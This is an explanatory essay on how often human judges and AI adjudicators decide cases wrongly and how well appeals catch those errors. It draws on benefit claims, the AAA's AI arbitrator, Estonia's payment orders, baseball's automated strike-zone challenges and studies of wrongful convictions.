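# Wrong decisions by human judges and AI, and how well appeals correct them

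## How AI takes part in deciding cases, and what an appeal does

In an appeal, a person who has lost a case asks someone else to review the decision and change it if it is wrong. Courts have offered appeals for centuries, and many government agencies and companies now offer something similar to people whose claims they refuse. These processes developed around human adjudicators, the judges, officials and arbitrators who apply rules to the facts of a case and decide it. An adjudicator can now be an AI system. AI also assists human adjudicators, for instance by scoring a defendant's risk or drafting a judgment for a judge to edit.

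### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a warehouse worker called Ruth hurts her back and applies for a disability benefit. Under the rules of this invented scheme, the agency pays anyone who is unable to work for at least a year. Applicants must apply within 90 days of stopping work, but the agency may accept a late application if there was a good reason for the delay. Ruth applies on day 104. An official reads her file, finds a doctor's remark that she could do seated work, and refuses her application. That refusal is the first decision, meaning the one made before any appeal.

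The official had to answer three kinds of question. Whether Ruth can sit through a working day is a question of fact, settled by evidence. Whether "unable to work" means unable to do her old job or unable to do any job is a question of law, and the answer should be the same for every applicant. Whether to excuse the two weeks' delay is a matter of discretion, because the scheme leaves the official a choice, and two careful officials could choose differently without either being wrong. Reviewers usually correct a mistake of law more readily than a finding of fact or a discretionary choice. A mistake of law can also harm more people, since an agency that misreads "unable to work" harms everyone in Ruth's position, while an official who misreads her medical report harms only her.

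Ruth appeals to a tribunal. She explains that the doctor examined her before a second injury, and she brings a newer report. The tribunal finds that she cannot sit for more than an hour, excuses the delay because she was in hospital, and replaces the refusal with an award backdated to her application. It could instead have sent the case back for the agency to decide again. The award is final if nobody appeals further, just as the wrong refusal would have been if Ruth had not appealed.

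### Advice and drafts

An agency or court could give AI one of four levels of involvement in a case like Ruth's. At the lowest level, AI gives advice and a person decides. The usual example is a risk score, which estimates a defendant's chance of committing another offence by comparing them with records of past defendants. The judge sees the score before ruling on bail. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) classes such tools as predictive AI, which looks for patterns in historical data, rather than generative AI, which can summarise and draft. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) reports that judges in common-law countries use AI in bail and sentencing but resist it in the core work of judging. *JudgeGPT* also found caution about AI in the United States, partly because of early trouble with risk scores.

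At the next degree, AI writes a draft that a person turns into a decision. Brazil, where people go to court more than almost anywhere else, does this extensively. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The Supreme Court began using a writing tool named MARIA in December 2024. Among other things, it can condense each justice's position into the format of the court's minutes, according to MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024). The OECD's *GaIA* (2026) describes a tool of that name that helps appellate judges and their staff draft case summaries and decisions in the judge's own style, with humans in control of the final decision. A litigant in Brazil who appeals may therefore find AI involved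 in the appeal too.

A 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) governs the use of AI in the country's courts. It sorts uses by risk and bans some, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, as Ferrari and colleagues explain. AI training is mandatory in the courts, mainly for judges, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

Chinese courts also use AI to draft judgments. Ferrari and colleagues describe a national system, Same Type Case Reference, that finds and analyses similar past cases and drafts judgments, and judges in Shenzhen have begun to use large language models to help write their decisions. Lim and Akdemir consider China arguably the most advanced adopter of AI in adjudication. Some regional projects there are called "robojudge", but the label doesn't reliably show how much a human still does, as the Estonian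 case below illustrates.

### A decision with human sign-off: the AAA's AI arbitrator

At the third degree, AI works out the result and a person signs it. The clearest current example comes from arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR, with its international arm) launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties. The association explained in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* that it trained the tool on past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Both parties must opt in. The tool takes only cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out that this excludes every dispute that depends on whether a witness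 is believable.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, set out the procedure. The claimant pays $2,500 and files a claim. If the other side agrees to take part, each side in turn has ten business days to submit its arguments and documents. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects, for example because of bias or lack of diligence, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another. The AI then analyses the main issues, the arbitrator can comment on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties'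 comments.

Under the rules, the parties in such a case consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The American Arbitration Association assures parties on its web page, *AI Arbitrator*, that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. Either description could be accurate, depending on what the arbitrator does with the draft. An arbitrator who studies the documents and reaches a view of the dispute has made an AI-assisted decision, which is one that a person makes after receiving an AI's prediction, summary, draft or recommendation. If the arbitrator only skims the draft and signs it, the result is an AI-made decision, which is one whose outcome an AI system sets, even if a person signs it without re-examining the case. The parties have no good way of telling which they received, because they see neither the AI's analysis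 of the issues nor its draft award. The five-day deadline alone is little evidence that the arbitrator only skimmed the draft, since five days may be ample for a small case decided on documents.

The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures do not measure whether the awards are right. The share of drafts that arbitrators substantially rewrite would be more informative, although a low share could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators are not reading them carefully.

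After the arbitrator signs the award, a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator may not revisit anything else. Parties who want more protection can agree at the start that the award will be advisory only. Otherwise they must go to court, where the grounds for challenging an award are narrow. A Canadian decision has set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, but Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone would detect such reliance without a glaring fault such as an invented citation.

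The arrangement may soon affect more people. The 2026 rules apply to any two-party dispute on the association's digital platform, and Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reported plans to extend the tool to other industries and larger claims during the year. However, the association's web page still describes it as a service for construction cases.

### A decision with no human, and the Estonian "robot judge"

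At the fourth degree, nobody looks at the case before the decision takes effect. Online platforms work this way when a classifier deletes a post that no employee has read. Among courts, people most often cite Estonia's, but mistakenly. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the report misleading and said the public sector had neither such a project nor the ambition to start one. The machine-learning projects the ministry had under way transcribed hearings and removed names from judgments.

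Estonia has a fast procedure for debts of up to €8,000, which is probably one reason the story of its robot judge persists. A creditor applies online, algorithms prepare a payment order from the information that the parties supply, and the order has the force of a judgment. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) calls the procedure semi-automated because court staff still deal with matters such as jurisdiction and whether the documents reached the debtor. It also notes that the official description does not expressly tell the parties that software produces the initial decision. The procedure is for debtors who have no substantial objection, so there is little to weigh, and the software is far from being a robot judge. The procedure is common, though. Luha, in *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, counted 31,120 payment-order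 cases that year and 37,538 other civil cases.

Estonian courts agreed to stop processing payment orders for consumer credit for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. In such cases the law requires the court to check that the lender lent responsibly, but the fast procedure has no step for this check. "We're just creating more debtors," said Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of the Harju District Court. Debtors could have objected, but apparently too few did to solve the problem, and judges looking across many cases had to act instead.

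Estonia's plans for its courts up to 2030 include using AI to draft decisions in standardised cases, while judges keep final responsibility. In 2020 the country's chief justice, Villu Kõve, did not rule out letting AI resolve some standard matters from beginning to end, with people involved only in disputes or appeals. Under that system, an appeal would be the first time a person considered the case.

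### What an appeal is for

The most familiar purpose of an appeal is to correct errors, as when the tribunal gave Ruth the benefit she was entitled to. Appeals also keep the law uniform. If one office takes "unable to work" to mean "unable to do any job" and another takes it to mean "unable to do the old job", a ruling from a higher body settles the meaning for both. Appeals can also affect cases that nobody appeals, because an official who knows that a tribunal may overturn a careless refusal has a reason to take care with every case. Economists have built much of their theory of appeals on this incentive. Finally, an appeal gives the loser a hearing. Ruth got to explain herself to someone who had to consider and answer what she said, which would have had some value even if she had lost again.

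AI affects each of these purposes differently. If every office uses the same model, it may apply the same reading of the rules everywhere, but that uniformity is only worth having if the reading is correct. The threat of reversal does not make software more careful. It can influence the people who build, buy or supervise the system, but only if they hear about the reversals. The hearing may matter more than before if no person has yet read the file.

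People loosely use "appeal" for three different checks. In an internal reconsideration, another official of the same agency looks at Ruth's file again. This is quick and cheap, but the second official follows the same guidance as the first and may use the same AI. In an appeal proper, a separate body such as a tribunal can consider whether the decision was right and can usually replace it if it was wrong. In judicial review, which is narrower, a court considers whether the agency acted lawfully, for example whether it gave Ruth a fair chance to put her case. If the agency acted unlawfully, the court normally sends the case back without deciding whether she is disabled.

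All of these happen only if somebody complains. In an audit, a checker chooses which decisions to review, usually at random, whether or not anyone appealed. Lim and Akdemir found that common-law courts tend to treat reliability as accuracy in the individual case, which the opposing parties test by argument, while Chinese courts put more weight on the reliability of the system as a whole and on central oversight. Appeals fit the common-law approach and audits are closer to the Chinese one, but a country can use both.

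### Bias, noise and the direction of mistakes

How much an appeal can achieve depends on what kind of mistakes the first adjudicator makes. Suppose two benefit offices each decide 100 applications, and we know that in each office 60 applicants are entitled to benefits and 40 are not.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled applicants wrongly refused | 12 | 7 |
| Applicants wrongly granted the benefit | 2 | 7 |
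| Error rate (wrong decisions out of 100) | 14% | 14% |
| Wrong decisions that an applicant has reason to appeal | 12 | 7 |

The offices have the same error rate, but Office A shows bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction, here towards refusal. In everyday speech, the word means prejudice against a group, which is one form of bias. Office B errs equally in both directions. Nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received, so appeals could in principle correct 12 of the 14 mistakes in Office A but only half of those in Office B. An agency that wants to correct wrongful grants has to find them itself.

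Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. If ten officials each decided Ruth's file, perhaps six would grant the benefit and four would refuse it, so her result depends on which official decides it. If the same file went ten times through an AI system that treats any mention of seated work as proof of fitness, the system would refuse her every time. Its decisions would have no noise, but they would all be wrong. The system would also refuse every other applicant whose doctor used similar words. If there are 300 of them, all entitled to the benefit, and 30 appeal and win, the other 270 wrong refusals stay in place unless somebody traces the fault that caused the 30.

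Some people would accept an AI ruling because it can be appealed. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat suggests letting an AI judge rule on minor matters such as traffic tickets if all parties consent and can appeal to a human judge. A right of appeal may well be enough for a traffic ticket. For a disability benefit, or a decision that a court or agency repeats thousands of times, whether it is enough depends on how often the AI is wrong, who appeals, and what the reviewer can see and change. When AI makes the first decision, how many of its mistakes will an appeal system designed for human judges correct, and what would have to change for it to correct enough of them?

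## Choosing a yardstick for a wrong decision

The comparison of the two benefit offices relied on the assumption that 60 of every 100 applicants were entitled to the benefit. A real agency has no list of who is entitled, so somebody has to work out which decisions were wrong using a yardstick, the standard for counting a decision as right or wrong. The same decisions can have several error rates, one for each yardstick. If a company advertises an AI system as 95% accurate on benefit claims, it may mean that the system agrees with past officials in 95% of cases, or that tribunals upheld 95% of the refusals that people appealed. Neither figure measures how many entitled people the system refused.

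### Five verdicts on one refusal

The official's refusal of Ruth's application was right by some yardsticks and wrong by others.

| Yardstick | What a checker compares the refusal with | Verdict on the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Later facts | Ruth's actual ability to work over the following year | Wrong, if she stayed unable to work |
| An answer built into an experiment | The answer an experimenter had in mind when writing a file like hers | Right, if the experimenter meant the file to show that she could do seated work |
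| The majority view of qualified adjudicators | The decisions of ten officials on the same file | Wrong, by six to four |
| The view of a higher body | The tribunal's decision | Wrong |
| The procedure followed | The steps the official should have taken | Right if reading the file was enough, wrong if the official should have asked when the doctor examined her |

Facts that emerge later can show that a decision was wrong without relying on another adjudicator's opinion. If DNA shows that a prisoner did not commit the crime, the conviction was wrong whatever any court thought of it. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, the law professor Michael Hasday (2025) suggests testing AI on transcripts of trials where such evidence later confirmed or contradicted the verdict. But this kind of proof exists for only some cases, usually those where somebody looked for it. Exonerations reveal wrongful convictions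 but almost nothing about wrongful acquittals. A decision that later facts prove wrong may also have been reasonable at the time. The official did not know about Ruth's second injury, so the refusal was wrong but may have been reasonable on the file. Anyone counting errors should record whether each came from missing evidence or poor reasoning, because an agency prevents the first kind by collecting better evidence and the second by training its officials or fixing its AI.

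An experimenter can write a case with a clear legal answer and give it to both judges and AI systems. Everyone then decides the same case, which seldom happens in real courts, but the score measures agreement with the experimenter's answer. The law professor Eric Posner found that AI models followed the legal rule where sympathy for a defendant swayed human judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Judged by the rule, the human judges erred, but Posner suggested that the AI's strictness may itself be a weakness.

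The majority view of qualified adjudicators shows whether Ruth was unlucky in the official she got. This yardstick works on real files, but it is expensive and can't detect a mistake that most of the group makes. If the agency had trained all ten officials to misread "unable to work" in the same way, they would all make the same mistake and their vote would be unanimous. Comparing an AI system with a single judge is an even weaker test because, as the Law Gazette pointed out, saying that a robot got a case wrong assumes that the judge it was compared with got it right.

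One yardstick is a higher court's view, which the legal system treats as correct. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that its members were "infallible only because we are final", a remark Hasday quotes. But higher courts mostly see cases that somebody chose to appeal, and they often defer, which means leaving a decision in place unless the mistake is plain. Using this yardstick to judge an appeal system is also circular. If whatever the higher court decides counts as right, it can never be wrong, and the mistakes it fails to correct are missing from the statistics.

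A reviewer can check procedure without taking a view on the outcome, by looking at whether the adjudicator read the evidence, applied the right rule, heard both sides and gave reasons. An adjudicator can do all of this and still misjudge the case. The check is less informative for AI, because an AI system can write tidy reasons that had little to do with how it reached the result, a problem Posner also raised. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), argues for evaluating the result and ignoring the process.

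### Consensus: baseball's strike zone

Hasday describes three ways to show that a "robot judge" is more accurate than a human one. The simplest is consensus, where everyone involved accepts that the machine is better. Hasday knows of no such consensus in law, but professional baseball has one. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, according to Hasday. A tracking system can measure the pitch to within a fraction of an inch, and even people who oppose robot umpires agree that the machine is more accurate.

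Major League Baseball (MLB) still had to choose which strike zone the machine would apply. The written zone, in use since 1996 according to FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How*, runs from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. It is three-dimensional, and a pitch that touches any part of it is a strike. Umpires usually called a ball if the pitch only clipped the bottom of the front or the top of the back. The zone they enforced was closer to an oval, and its size changed with the count of balls and strikes, according to the MLB Players Association. MLB tried several versions for the machine, including a three-dimensional one, and adopted a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. If an umpire called a ball on a pitch that clipped the back of the old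 zone, the call broke the written rule but followed custom, and it may also be correct under the new rule.

The choice of yardstick also changed how umpires behaved. In 2025 the league began grading them with a smaller margin for error around the edge of the strike zone. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that umpires then called more balls. Their accuracy rose on pitches outside the zone and fell by 1.7 percentage points on pitches inside it. Because 68% of their calls were on pitches outside the zone, overall accuracy rose to a record 92.83%. A benefits agency that grades decisions by overall accuracy could create a similar problem. If most applicants are not entitled to benefits, an official or AI system can improve its score by refusing more people, including some who are entitled.

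In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players appeal an umpire's ball or strike call to an automated system. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call at once, without help from the bench. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. Players made 10,557 challenges over the season, or 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

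The 54% is a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. It is far above the umpires' error rate because players challenge calls that look wrong. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls three weeks into the season. The machine corrected about 2.3 calls a game over the year, while umpires had missed about 10.9 a game in 2025. Most missed calls therefore probably stood, even though the reviewer was nearly perfect.

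Hasday suggests that courts could copy baseball's arrangement by letting a litigant appeal from a human judge to an AI one. The litigant would have to pay the other side's legal fees if the AI agreed with the human. This penalty would discourage weak appeals, as the one in baseball does, but it might also deter a benefit claimant from making a strong one.

Hasday uses a formula to explain why baseball reached a consensus and law has not. Call a case determinate if all judges who fully reviewed the evidence would agree on the result. Out of every 100 cases, let A be the number that are determinate and B the number that are not. Let C be the share of determinate cases that humans get wrong and D the share that AI gets wrong. A consensus that AI is more accurate can form if

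A × (C − D) > B

The left side is AI's lead on the clear cases. The right side is the most it could fall behind on the disputable cases, which would happen if it got every one wrong and humans got every one right. If the left side is larger, AI makes fewer wrong decisions overall, however the disputable cases are judged. In Hasday's example, 95 of 100 pitches are clear. Umpires miss 8% of those and the machine misses none, so the machine's lead is 7.6 pitches, which is more than the 5 disputable ones.

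Few areas of law could meet this condition. If humans err in 8% of determinate cases and AI in none, at least 93 of every 100 cases must be determinate. If only 70 are, AI falls short even when humans get a fifth of them wrong, because its lead is only 14 cases and 30 are disputable. Baseball may meet the condition less comfortably than the example suggests. FanGraphs' figures imply that about 98% of missed calls in 2025 were within a ball's width of the edge of the zone, and some of those were corner pitches on which people dispute the rule itself.

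Hasday expects most litigation to fall short because lawyers tend to bring disputable cases, and because courts rely on witnesses, whereas baseball has cameras. Asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications come closer, since lawyers do not select the hard ones. Benefit claims like Ruth's probably do too, although their facts still come from doctors and applicants.

### Comparison: later facts and appeal decisions

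Without a consensus, an evaluator can compare humans and AI on some measurement. Hasday says this argument takes three steps. People must agree on what the legal decision is for, choose a number that measures how well decisions serve that purpose, and show that AI scores better. The usual example is bail. Supporters of risk scores say that bail decisions should prevent flight and crime while jailing as few people as possible, so they compare how many released defendants miss court or get arrested again at a given release rate. In a 2018 study that Hasday cites, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that an algorithm could cut jail rates by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime.

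Critics dispute each step. Some argue that ending racial disparities is an equally important aim of bail. Others reject the measurements, because a defendant who misses court may have fled or had a sick child to look after, and because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Others doubt that the scores predict any better than people do. The data also can't show whether a detention was necessary, because a defendant in jail has little chance to flee or reoffend.

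Unlike bail, most areas of law lack either a single agreed aim or a later event that shows whether a decision met it. Sentencing has several accepted aims, which can conflict. In contract law, lawyers broadly agree that the aim is to find out what the parties intended, but no later event reveals it.

Volokh proposed asking a panel of experts, such as retired judges, whether they find AI's written opinions more persuasive than human ones. This measure could apply more widely, but Hasday objects that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a father pushes a baby stroller through it. A clever opinion in favour of fining him might make a reader less sure of his innocence without making the fine correct. People may also disagree about who the experts are.

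Hasday would instead test how well AI matches appeal decisions. A court would assign cases at random to human and AI judges of the same rank, and higher-ranking human judges would review their decisions. Whichever group the reviewers agreed with more often would count as more accurate. AI could outscore human judges on this test, but could at best match them on a test that treated ordinary judges' decisions as the right answers.

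Hasday uses the US Board of Immigration Appeals as an example. Its 23 judges each decide an estimated five appeals per working day, generally alone and without a written decision. Some of them would move up to a new reviewing court, and AI judges would take their seats. The new court would then review a random sample of decisions by both the human and the AI judges. In any such test, Hasday would leave out cases that depend on watching a witness, and cases in which the higher court overrules a precedent that the lower judges had to follow.

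The random sample is the best part of the proposal because it removes the distortion that comes from people choosing which decisions to appeal. Hasday would also compare the share of decisions that people appeal, on the theory that losers are more likely to appeal a wrong decision. This evidence is much weaker, because a low share can also mean that people gave up or did not know they could object, as may have happened with Estonia's payment orders.

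In the matching test, reviewers should decide each case afresh, because reviewers who defer would leave wrong decisions from both groups in place. They should not know whether a human or an AI system made the decision, and they should work without AI, or at least without the system they are testing. Where AI helps appellate judges with their drafts, as it does in Brazil, a high match might partly reflect the same model's influence on both decisions. Whatever the precautions, an AI system that predicts the appeal court perfectly will also copy its mistakes.

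### Process: following the majority

The remaining argument for AI's accuracy rests on how it reaches decisions. Hasday imagines an AI judge that predicts how each qualified human judge would rule and then adopts the majority's view. The justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, a mathematical result that under certain conditions a group's majority is more likely to be right than a single member. Hasday lists four conditions: the decision must have two possible outcomes, a defined group of judges must be equally qualified to hear the case, they must decide independently, and each must be equally likely to be assigned the case. A motion to dismiss a lawsuit in a US federal trial court roughly meets these conditions. A commercial service called Pre/Dicta already predicts how individual judges will rule on such motions.

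Even good predictions of how each judge would vote can leave the majority view unclear. Suppose the AI gives judges A and B each a two-in-three chance of granting a motion, and judge C no chance. Counting each judge's likelier vote produces a two-to-one majority for granting it. But if one of the three judges is picked at random, the chance of a denial is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) ÷ 3, or 5/9, so this method favours denial. Hasday thinks the second method is better in theory, but warns that it may give too much weight to predictable judges. The choice of method could decide a case, so the court should make it openly and not leave it to a programmer.

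With either method, the AI can be no more accurate than the majority it copies. The theorem assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, which is false where most judges misread the same rule. The AI also needs new, independent human decisions. Judges who see its predictions may stop deciding independently, and if it replaced all judges, it would have only old decisions to copy. Similarly, the US federal sentencing guidelines were based largely on past sentences and then influenced new ones, so Hasday concludes that nobody can recover what judges would have done without them.

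### Whether hard cases have a right answer

Every yardstick so far assumes that a decision can be right or wrong. According to Hasday, Volokh turned to persuasiveness because he considers law too indeterminate for anyone to measure the accuracy of decisions. The legal realists of the early twentieth century held that judges' experience and social setting, as well as the rules, shape their decisions. Some realists denied that rules settle any case. If they were right, calling a decision wrong would mean only that the speaker would have decided differently.

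The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply in 1958, which is that some cases being hard does not make every case hard. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. People can argue about whether it covers roller skates or a toy car, but it plainly forbids driving an ordinary car there. Lawyers who study published appeals can easily get the impression that every case is hard, because those are the cases that somebody thought worth contesting. But an agency that handles thousands of claims sees many questions with plain answers, such as whether someone applied within 90 days.

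People can easily be overconfident about which answers are plain, though. In 2023 Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and asks her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park and a hotel for the weekend. Barrett thought it common sense that the parent had not authorised this, but in a survey Hasday cites, only 8% of non-lawyers thought the babysitter had broken the instruction. An agency should therefore not let one lawyer decide which of its cases are clear. It can have several adjudicators decide a sample independently, check that they have the law right, and then see where they agree.

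When careful adjudicators still disagree about a case, a range of acceptable answers is a better yardstick than a single answer. Either answer to Ruth's late application may fall within the range, but an official who excused men and refused women would be wrong. No individual decision within the range is an error, but noise still matters to the people who get the harsher answer. AI could remove that noise or reproduce it. Hasday suggests that a machine could call disputed corner pitches strikes 60% of the time, while Posner prefers to leave close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Courts would be reluctant to decide cases openly by lottery, even though litigants already face something like one when different judges would decide their case differently.

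### Yardsticks for a payment, a bail decision and a sentence

For a payment entitlement like Ruth's, the best available yardstick is a fresh decision by qualified people on each case in a random sample, including cases where the agency paid. Two reviewers should decide each case without seeing the first decision, and should obtain any evidence a careful official would have asked for. A third reviewer should examine their disagreements and mark a case as disputed if both answers are defensible. All three should follow the courts' reading of "unable to work", so that a misreading common among officials does not count as correct. If 20 of 200 decisions prove wrong and another 10 are disputed, the agency can report an error rate between 10% and 15%.

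A bail decision rests on a forecast, so the right yardstick is what defendants later do, but only across many decisions. If a judge releases 100 defendants who each have a 10% risk of missing court or being arrested again, about ten will do so, and that alone does not make any of those ten releases a mistake. If 25 do, somebody underestimated the risk. A comparison between judges and AI should hold the release rate constant, count violent offences separately from minor arrests, and report the results by race. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, evaluators can compare strict judges with lenient ones to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In an appeal against detention, the yardstick should instead be whether the law allowed detention on the evidence available at the hearing.

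No later fact can settle whether a criminal sentence was right, because people who disagree about the purpose of punishment also disagree about which facts would count. A reviewer can still check for plain errors, such as a sentence above the legal maximum or a wrongly counted conviction that belongs to somebody else. To assess the length, evaluators can ask a panel of judges to sentence the same offender independently. If ten judges choose between two and four years, a seven-year sentence needs an explanation. An AI system that always chose the middle of the panel's range would look perfect even if all ten judges were too harsh, so evaluators should report its distance from the panel as disagreement, not error.

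## Measuring how often human judges are wrong

An AI adjudicator that gets 10% of cases wrong is an improvement only if human judges get more than 10% wrong. Courts don't publish an error rate for their judges, because judges don't know which of their decisions are wrong when they make them. Researchers have estimated the rate indirectly, for example from prisoners who later proved their innocence or from cases that two people decided separately. Their estimates range from about 4% to more than 25%, partly because they studied different kinds of cases and measured errors in different ways.

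### Exonerations from death row

An exoneration is an official finding that a convicted person is no longer legally responsible for the crime. The US National Registry of Exonerations lists 3,797 since 1989, according to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*. To turn such a count into an error rate, researchers need to know how many convictions were seriously re-examined. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a figure obtained by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) called this claim "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. Almost all the exonerations came from murder and rape cases, while the convictions included burglary, car theft and drug possession, for which hardly anyone checks whether prisoners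 are innocent.

Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine nearly all of them, usually several times. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. The share who were innocent was probably higher. Many of the prisoners had spent only a year or two on death row, whereas exonerations took ten years on average. More than a third had left death row for an ordinary prison sentence, after which lawyers and courts largely stopped looking for mistakes. These prisoners were about one eighth as likely to be exonerated as those still facing execution.

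To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Ten are exonerated in the first decade, and 490 others have their sentences reduced to life in prison at the end of that decade. Of the 500 who remain on death row, another ten are exonerated in the second decade. Dividing all 20 exonerations by 1,000 gives 2%. Survival analysis instead divides each decade's exonerations by the number of prisoners on death row at the start of that decade, which gives 1% for the first and 2% for the second. A prisoner whose sentence was not reduced would therefore have a 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%, chance of exoneration over the two decades. Using the real dates, Gross and colleagues estimated a 4.1% chance after 21.4 years, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%.

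The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which Gross and colleagues doubt. Courts take the most care just before an execution, so executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent. But courts and governors also reduce sentences when they doubt a prisoner's guilt, so prisoners moved off death row are probably more likely to be innocent. When the researchers assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that resentenced prisoners had twice the average chance of exoneration, the estimate rose from 4.1% to 4.4%. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were actually guilty, the 4.1% estimate would fall to 3.7%. Gross and colleagues consider 4.1% conservative because some innocent prisoners fail to prove their innocence even after 20 years.

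They also warn against applying the figure to other crimes. Prosecutors may pursue cases with weak evidence when somebody has died, which would make wrongful convictions more common for murder than for burglary, but no data confirm this. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and courts rarely review them. The method is even less useful for a benefits tribunal, since nobody spends ten years reinvestigating a refusal like Ruth's.

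### Judge and jury in the same trial

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 American jury trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the trials where the jury reached a verdict. The National Center for State Courts asked judges the same question in 290 trials in 2000 and 2001 and found 77% agreement. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues described the rate as essentially unchanged after almost 50 years. But judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree in 62% of trials by chance.

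Disagreements between judge and jury give a minimum for their average error rate. In 100 trials with 77% agreement, they disagree about 23 defendants. If each defendant is either guilty or not guilty, either the judge or the jury must be wrong in each of those 23 trials. So at least 23 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 11.5%.

The minimum leaves out trials in which judge and jury are both wrong. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, estimated how many of these there are. In the simplest version of the method, judge and jury are each right with the same probability, p, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

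agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the judge and jury each have a probability p of 0.87 of being right, independently of each other, both are right in about 75.7% of trials and both are wrong in 1.7%. They would then agree in about 77% of trials, as the National Center found, and juries would be wrong in about 13%. The same calculation for the 1950s trials gives a jury error rate of 11%. A p of 0.13 would also fit the 77%, because a judge and jury who were both usually wrong would agree just as often. Spencer uses the higher value, while recognizing that it may be too high.

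Spencer treats 87% as a ceiling on the jury's accuracy because the two assumptions probably make juries look more accurate than they are. Judges have more experience and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not. If judges are ten percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate of the jury's accuracy falls to 82%. Judge and jury also hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool both. If both were wrong in 10 of the 77 trials on which they agreed, they would have made 20 mistakes in those trials and 23 in the trials on which they disagreed. That is 43 mistakes in 200 verdicts, an error rate of 21.5%, and the agreement rate would still be 77%.

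Spencer also built a more detailed model that used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. For every 100 defendants, it gives approximately these results:

| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Convicts, out of 28 who are not guilty | 7 | 11 |
| Acquits, out of 72 who are guilty | 10 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 17 | 12 |

The judges would make fewer mistakes than the juries overall but would convict more innocent people. About one in ten jury convictions is wrong, more than twice the rate that Gross and colleagues estimated for death sentences. But the two figures come from different kinds of cases, and Spencer's is uncertain. The 290 trials took place in four areas, and the National Center chose two of them because their juries often failed to agree. The model may also count some defendants as "not guilty" only because the evidence against them was weak. Spencer considers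 the estimates only a reason for more studies.

Error rates also depend on how hard the cases are. In part of the 1950s data, judge and jury agreed in 91% of the trials where the judge thought the evidence was clear, but in 59% of those the judge thought were close. Comparing an AI system's score on routine applications with the error rate of judges in contested trials would therefore be misleading.

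### Asylum judges who receive cases at random

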